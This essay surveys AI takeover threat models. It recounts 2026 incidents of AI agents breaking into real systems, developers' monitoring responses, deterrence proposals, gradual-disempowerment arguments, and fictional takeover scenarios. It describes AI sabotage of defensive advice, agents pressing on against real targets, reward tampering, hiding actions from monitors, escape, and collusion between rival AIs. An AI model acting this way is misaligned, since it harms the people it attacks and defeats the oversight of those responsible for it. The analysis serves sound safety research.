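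Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested a way to catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo expected the AI to run many impressive defensive projects but leave out the few that mattered. People would notice that its priorities differed from theirs, but could not tell whether this was reasonable disagreement or sabotage. He compared this to how the public sees OpenAI today. In his view, OpenAI could do more to prevent a concentration of power, but it can always say that it has other priorities.

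Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thought the company's power was closer to what the American government and most of civil society would have if they pressured OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepted that this could work if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it.

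How much defenders can rely on an AI they don't trust depends on how easily they can check its work. They can measure whether a filter removes particles from the air, even if they don't trust the AI that designed it. They can also require an AI to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, then check the proof with a small, simple program. It is much harder to check whether an AI has left out the best idea, or whether its advice about another AI is honest. Untrusted AI could therefore help more with securing buildings and code than with deciding which AIs to trust.

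A loyal AI might be developed too late to stop a misaligned one. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, and he expected careful alignment work to delay a developer by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because building the factories and robots for a physical takeover would take years. His argument is weaker for a cyberattack or a pandemic, which could take less time. Buterin's worst case, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, was a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it find every further improvement before anyone else.

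Yudkowsky objected that useful defences don't appear just because the technology for them exists. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk chatbot users out of delusions that their chatbots seemed to encourage. He added that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences against the next pandemic.

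## How developers, governments and the public respond

Yudkowsky doubted that people would build good defences just because they could. In the classic stories they have no time to try, because the AI wins before they have decided anything. Critics make a similar complaint about a passive public in stories where people lose influence slowly. If an AI took months or years to become dangerous, people could respond in several ways, but each has requirements:

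| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Notice what the AI is doing | Someone has to keep records, read them and recognise a problem |
| Shut it down | People have to know where its copies run and control those computers |
| Withhold computing power | Governments have to know who has the chips |
| Pass laws | Legislators have to agree in time, and regulators need staff who can test an AI |
| Threaten a rival country's project | A state has to see the project, be able to damage it, and make others believe that it would |

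Most responses depend on people finding out about the project, because they can't shut down or sabotage one they don't know about. Legislators could act before an incident, though they usually wait for one.

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times without anyone intending it. None of the agents was attempting a takeover, but the incidents show how long people took to notice and what they did next.

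### Who noticed, and when

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run instructions on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

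Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it on August 11, while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and told the Australian government on September 10. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) puts the whole delay at 84 days. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for the first 54. It attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

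OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the break-in on September 24, Australian time, about 14 weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

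OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own records two days later. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. The exercises asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

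Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model, which Anthropic had built only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

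By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's automatic security checks had removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic took only a day to find break-ins up to three months old. The evidence had been in its records, but Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test model to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes how the model, Claude Mythos 5 running without its safeguards against hacking, then took actions the institute had not authorised. The institute counted 19 of them in 122 test runs. In one case, the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes to accept, rejected malicious code. Projects check strangers' contributions anyway, so this defence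 didn't depend on anyone suspecting an AI. The institute reported the episode on August 4 and found no real-world harm.

By reading their own records, the developers found the break-ins at Medicare and at the two organisations that Anthropic reached. The victims had not noticed them. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers can catch break-ins this way only if the AI is running on their own computers and they check the records. They would miss a copy running on somebody else's servers, although Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves out.

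### What the developers did

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes its further steps. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

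OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators for closer examination. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. Noticing took 54 days in the Medicare case. If this system worked as planned, it would take about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

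In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. Later that month METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

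Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company gives up income when it shelves a product, but may not when it briefly pauses training.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes precautions the company took before the incidents. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in over 10% of them, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But this work largely overlooked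 tests run by other companies, where the break-ins happened. Anthropic's human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

These companies did far more than anyone does in the classic stories, but they chose when to stop and restart, while their rivals kept training. The median model leads Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a two-week pause could use up more than a quarter of a typical lead. A company that paused alone for six months would expect others to pass it. Anthropic distinguishes slowing one company from slowing the whole field, which would require governments and companies to agree on limits they can verify. It wants the industry to adopt such a mechanism as soon as possible.

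### What governments and voters did

The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the Medicare incident and consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. It also plans an AI safety law for 2027. In the United States, an official confirmed to Reuters in September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not enforceable in court. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

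By early December, members of Congress had also written three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve and could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Epoch AI's index has had five or six new leaders a year, and at that rate about eight models would take the top place in that time.

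British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the world was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four safeguards he asked for: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and use for the public good. The American institute that tests AI has an annual budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

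The public has some influence too. In a poll for the newsletter Transformer, voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. The Democrats, who retake Congress in January 2027, argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). This pressure takes effect over election cycles, and the next presidential election is in 2028.

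No government has tried to stop a dangerous AI by withholding computing power, so there is only indirect evidence about whether this would work. In December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, about allegations that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. He said he had been unaware of it. Buterin's proposed emergency cut of 90–99% in the world's computing power would need much better records of where chips are, because chips that nobody can find would keep running.

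### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Governments could also stop one another. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

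A country close to building a superintelligence may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and will endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals have reason to disable the project either way, and if the country expects them to, it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to damage. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

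*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks. It runs from spying to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. To keep a conflict on the lower rungs, the paper recommends that states make the ladder public, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. It also rejects a single national project to win the race, because satellites would spot it and rivals would attack it.

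We can use a simple game to estimate how good the threat has to be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues against it. Each of two states gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters in the paper, so the results below are illustrations.

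Suppose successful sabotage leaves the racing state with 1, because it has lost its investment, and the other state with 3, as if nobody had raced. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing alone is worth 4 − 3*s* on average, so a state whose rival is not racing does better not to race if *s* is above one-third. If the rival is already racing, holding back and attempting sabotage is worth 3*s* on average, which beats joining the race only if *s* is above two-thirds.

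The rival also has to find the project in time. If it had a 70% chance of noticing a secret project and a 45% chance of disabling one it had noticed, *s* would be about 32%, slightly too low to deter anyone. The risk of war also makes the threat of sabotage harder to believe. If each attempt had a 10% chance of starting a war in which each side lost 20 units, the attacker would lose an average of 2 units per attempt. Even sabotage that always worked would then be worth only 1 unit to the attacker, less than joining the race. The racing state would fear the war too, but it could doubt that its rival would attack.

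Critics of the AI race worry about how states would act on such fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, although they think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states cannot count AI power as they count missiles, so two rivals may each think they are winning. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The paper also mentions James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a state that merely feared losing its deterrent might still attack early in a crisis.

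Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, which is hard to combine with their proposal for deterrence, because deterrence works only if rival governments can still get in. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, such as isolating their computers and limiting who can reach the weights, makes access harder for both groups.

The main benefit of threatening sabotage would be to delay the lone-agent scenario, since a country that expects sabotage may not build an AI that would have no rival. But the threat deters the people in charge of a project, not its AI, and it would not restrain a government that mistakenly believed it had its AI under control. The agents in the 2026 incidents were taking routine tests, which no rival state would have seen as a bid for world domination.

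### Why today's incidents are weak evidence about stronger AIs

Anthropic found no run in which its models were pursuing a goal of their own. They were trying to complete an exercise, and for most of the time believed the systems they attacked were simulated. They had little reason to hide, so a developer that looked through the records could see what had happened. A misaligned AI that expected people to read those records would try to keep evidence of its actions out of them, so it could take much longer to detect than these break-ins did. It could also be detected sooner, because developers were barely looking in spring 2026 and now monitor far more.

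Tests before release don't reliably show how a model will behave afterward. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It was somewhat reassured that only the newest of its three models stopped by itself, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic has tested one cause of the behaviour by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Developers can therefore prevent some of this behaviour by repairing the environments, although Anthropic expects such repairs to get harder as models improve. A more capable AI might also misbehave for reasons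 unrelated to cheating.

People's reactions may not carry over to a worse event. Nobody died in these incidents, and a disaster might bring a much stronger response than two weeks without training. But the response has to come before the attack is over. In one of the Lag-Attack-Defense examples an attack takes 30 days, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in. Its new monitoring would leave plenty of time to stop an attack that slow, but AIs will probably attack faster as they improve, so people will have to keep getting faster at noticing. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the AI Security Institute is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warns that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

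## How people could lose control with no AI plotting it

People could lose their say over the future even if every AI kept to its assigned job, as Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic built up in 2026 would not detect this, because it is designed to catch AIs doing things they aren't allowed to do. Christiano thought AI would probably not go wrong as it does in the lone-agent scenario, though he expected something closer to that if takeoff were fast enough. In the first part of his alternative, society slowly loses its direction, and in the second, many automated systems break down at once.

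### Getting what we can measure

A campaign that wants a voter to choose a certain candidate can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping the voter find out whether that candidate would be good for the country is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help worked.

Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people achieve goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. A police force can measure reported crime, and a company can measure profit. At first, better scores mostly mean safer streets and better products. Later, the easiest way to cut reported crime may be to discourage people from reporting it, and the easiest way to raise profit may be to manipulate customers and regulators.

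People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the economy grows more complex, choosing the measures also becomes a job for systems that learn by trial and error, which need measurable goals of their own. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. In place of the lone agent's plan, this scenario has the combined effect of millions of systems that each improve a score.

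Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a small version of this problem in 1.5 million public conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude wrote a whole personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for such harm rose over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it, so a developer that trained its model to earn good ratings could encourage the behaviour unintentionally. The study measured the potential for harm, not what happened to users afterwards.

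### Many systems failing at once

The sudden failure in Christiano's essay does involve AIs that want power, but they have no common plan. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence for its own sake will score well too, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. If people then give more responsibility to AIs that seem trustworthy, they reward AIs for seeming trustworthy. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs, but found it very plausible that it would by default.

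For years these AIs might run companies, advise ministers and catch criminals, each behaving well because people could still cope with its failure and replace it. That reason disappears for all of them at about the same time, once society depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then start the breakdown. A few systems fail, the disturbance spreads, and the AIs that wanted influence all along now have more to gain from the aftermath than from following the rules. The crisis prompts them to act even if they have never communicated, whereas in the classic stories one AI chooses when to strike.

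A simple calculation shows why the breakdown might come as a surprise. If each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and *r* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) failures, including the first. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is above 1, the cascade can grow until no systems are left to disrupt. When the average incident has grown from one failure to two, *r* is already halfway to 1, but two failures would alarm nobody. Christiano added that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

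Once people had delegated the world's work to AIs, they couldn't simply take it back. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the AIs to 100 billion employees. Almost all of those able to undo the change would be AIs that didn't want to.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told a story in which no AI has to wait for its moment. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competition between companies is enough:

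1. Software firms sell assistants that study a company's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others copy the leaders.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. Critch calls them the production web. One of them builds an engineering assistant that improves the management assistant, and within a few years most of the companies have no human workers.
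4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.
6. Everyone finally agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then people depend on the factories and can't shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

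Critch then changed the details of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves, regulators demand detailed reports, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. The ending stays the same, so he attributed it to competitive pressure to produce. He called such a process robust because it continues after disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and people at the front can change places with those at the back.

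As a rough calculation, suppose automated companies produce 10% of all output and grow by 20% a year, while other companies grow by 5%. The automated ones will produce half of all output after about 16 years. If a government closed half of them today, it would delay that point by only about five years. If it instead used taxes to hold their growth to 12%, they would take about 34 years to reach half. Critch wanted people both to make individual AIs safe and to reduce the pressure on companies, and he thought technical researchers were neglecting the second task.

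Real processes can be less robust than his. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, faded after its main coordinators stopped.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning beyond companies in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved slowly and never seemed misaligned. People influence institutions on purpose, by voting, buying and investing. Institutions also serve people because they need people to run, and AI could end that dependence.

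Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so production follows what people want to buy. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and more production goes to things AI companies need, such as chips and power stations.

Culture has so far spread only through human minds, so a belief that badly harmed everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AIs can write, recommend and pass on ideas, including to one another, which weakens that check.

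States need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on machines for its security needs these people less. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since many of them give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

People can now use the economy, culture or the state to correct one of the others, as when voters make the state restrain a company or journalists expose a minister. This would become harder if people lost influence over all three. The richest companies could lobby governments and pay for media, the media would shape what voters want, and governments would write the tax and property laws that determine who has money. This could happen without any AI planning it if institutions kept choosing whatever works better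 without people.

Davidson, the Forethought researcher, asked why the same links wouldn't keep all three systems healthy, since they start out that way. He came to accept that competition could push people to hand power to AIs while they still had money. But he thought this would be disastrous mainly if those AIs were misaligned, which makes the argument closer to an ordinary worry about alignment.

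### Accumulated damage and wars between AIs

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, dire event, like the takeovers in the classic stories. An accumulative risk builds through smaller harms until society can't absorb a shock it would once have survived. Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

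Suppose a shock large enough to destroy a healthy society comes once in a thousand years on average. The chance of one in the next fifty years is about 5%. If the accumulated harms leave society so fragile that a once-in-fifty-years shock would destroy it, the chance rises to 64%. The final shock might have nothing to do with AI, and none of the earlier harms would look like an attempt to take over by itself.

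Gradual disempowerment could instead end in an orderly and prosperous society that people no longer control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list gradual disempowerment, accumulative risk and takeover by a misaligned AI separately. They argue that the three rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

Conflict between AIs could also harm people, even if none of the AIs intended it. In Critch's "flash war", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and set them to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the retaliation kills everyone. In his second version, people make the final decision, but they still retaliate because they have orders to and the system has misinformed them. People don't always follow such orders, though. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a warning of incoming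 American missiles as a false alarm.

Stock markets have had a mild version of this loss of control. In May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, though they soon recovered most of the loss. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. They could do this because every trader used exchanges under their authority, but no regulator has that kind of authority over two hostile countries.

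AIs might also fight because most of the damage falls on somebody else. Suppose two AIs want resources worth 100 units, a war would destroy 10 of them, and each AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each expects 54 units from war, so no split of the 100 would satisfy both, as with the overconfident sides in Goldstein's model. If the war also did 50 units of damage to people, the AIs' choice wouldn't change. If each AI had to bear half of that damage, it would expect only 29 units from war, and both would prefer an even split.

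Peace between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people either. In the fastest version of the production web, three groups of automated organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth into sectors, which they then cover with factories.

### Whether aligned AIs would warn their users

If AIs did what people wanted, people could ask them where all this was leading. In a reply to Critch, Christiano pointed out that an aligned company would also automate, join the production web and produce about as efficiently as the others. He asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. On this view, if owners end up powerless even though their AIs could have warned them, the AIs weren't aligned.

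In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his critique of the paper, Davidson applies similar reasoning to states. He agrees that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he finds it hard to see how these people would lose power too, unless their AIs were misaligned.

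Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AIs are aligned with. He expected AIs in a government or company to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control of the AIs and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI serving the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

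The example of the King may even support Davidson. One reader pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. If AIs took power in the same way, people would see a struggle much like an ordinary takeover.

But a warning might not be enough. Suppose a company's owner asks an honest AI whether to replace the managers with software. The AI might answer that owners will lose control within twenty years if all companies do this, but that a company that refuses alone will be bankrupt in three. The owner would probably automate. The AI would have been aligned with its user throughout, and every other owner could receive the same advice. A person's wishes may also conflict with each other. Somebody who would hate to lose influence may also prefer not to hear criticism of a favourite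 politician, and an AI that respects that preference does less to protect the person's influence.

AIs could help by proposing agreements as well as giving warnings. If every owner had such an AI, the AIs might work out a treaty that no group of people would have found. But the owners would still have to agree on how to share the gains, often with no obviously correct split. Some owners might not want a treaty. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders took such offers, the rest would struggle to compete without doing the same.

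### Whether people would sit still

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios make people too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts and argues that nearly all the feedback loops in them make matters worse. In these accounts, losing jobs weakens people, which makes them lose more influence, and little counteracts this. Another 2025 model he criticises, in which AI improves itself up to a technological singularity, assumes that limited resources are the only outside disruption.

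New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, so the conflict might be between two groups of people.

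He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before advanced AI exists. If enough people believed they were about to lose control, they might prevent it, and the prediction would turn out false. Different countries would probably react differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

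Christiano and Critch are less open to this criticism because both include reformers and cautious governments, though they expect competition to defeat them. Their weak point is their assumption about efficiency. A reader who greatly admired Critch's post still objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers might turn against firms that automate everything. Slow adoption would give people more time to react, although a country that automated quickly could still put pressure on the others.

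To work, resistance also has to come while people still have something to withhold, such as their labor. Suppose that workers who lose their jobs to AI want to stop it, that those who still have jobs can strike, and that the pressure on companies is proportional to the size of each group. The pressure is greatest when AI has replaced half of all workers. At 90%, it is back to what it was at 10%, although nine times as many people want change. Votes don't lose their force in this way as long as officials obey the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-run security forces to be able to hold off a revolt, so on their account people could lose control even if they revolted, provided they did so too late.

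Jedlička accepts that the world could follow the gradual path for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. His paper identifies forces that could change the path but doesn't estimate how strong they are, and the gradual accounts don't either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one route in a flowchart, from more capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. It classes this loss of control as unintentional, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen late, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Kulveit's paper and knew of no good solution.

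A slow takeoff gives people time to catch a lone AI, but it also gives companies and states time to become dependent on many AIs. One reader of Critch's post therefore concluded that a slower takeoff reduces the danger from a single AI much more than the danger from many, and that if takeoff is slow enough, most of the remaining risk comes from many AIs.

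## Takeover scenarios written since 2024 and what they assume about rivals

Since 2024, several authors have written scenarios that tell a takeover month by month. To do this, they had to settle questions that the classic stories left open, such as how far behind the next developer is, whether AIs help each other, and what governments do in the meantime. Some kept a single dangerous AI, and others gave it rivals, allies or a million weaker competitors.

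### Stories that keep a single dangerous AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stays closest to the classic picture of a lone AI. It includes a story about Sable, an AI whose abilities jump when its developer, Galvanic, finds a better way to run many copies on one problem. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company, hides, and later spreads an engineered disease. The survivors come to depend on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers. At first Sable avoids making itself much smarter because it can't be sure that a smarter version would share its goals. It never has to fight an AI of similar ability. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path, but offer it as one illustration of an ending they consider almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods.

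*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) gives people a larger part. An AI called U3 secretly escapes from its developer, OpenEye, and also lets spies take a copy. The copies outside the company work closely with those still inside. U3 pushes the United States and China into a war, which stops short of the nuclear exchange it had hoped for, and then releases engineered diseases. Some people keep resisting, but U3 has already recruited criminal groups and cults to help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can, and it wins by the end of 2026.

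Clymer's U3 has no rival AI, even after foreign spies steal it, because their copy is also U3. People oppose it, but they spend the decisive months fighting one another.

In the 2024 short story *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, people notice when an AI called ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind, and the company announces that it will focus on disabling ALICE. Within about a week, the American government has set up a defence programme and ALICE has contacted the president with demands. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares this story with Clymer's and several older ones. In the stories where an AI wins quickly, it usually escapes unnoticed, keeps improving, and has robots or human helpers to act for it. In Clymer's story, U3 can keep improving because its copies inside OpenEye still use the company's computers. An AI that had to improve itself on rented machines while governments hunted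 for it would probably advance much more slowly.

### Two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading company serious competitors. The leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of the others. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models, Agent-2, in February 2027.

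The theft doesn't help DeepCent for long, because OpenBrain has twice as much computing power and uses its own AIs to do research. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which makes a year's progress in AI methods every week. DeepCent is only two months behind, but at that speed the gap equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, so a small lead in time becomes a huge lead in ability, as it does for Bostrom's cyclists.

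Kokotajlo and colleagues treat 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as one character. They argue that individual copies don't mind being switched off, because OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time and resisting would only slow the group's work. The group as a whole still tries to protect itself and grow, as companies do.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned but doesn't try to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an escape would probably do it more harm than good, because somebody would eventually notice. If it stays, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4. Safety researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people's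 votes.

If the committee continues, Agent-4 builds an Agent-5 whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials come to rely on its advice. DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because his side is winning. In 2028 only DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments put AI in charge of factories and armed robots. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. It is supposed to serve both countries but serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

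This story ends with a lone agent that two rival AIs created by agreement. The second AI could have warned people, but it had no reason to.

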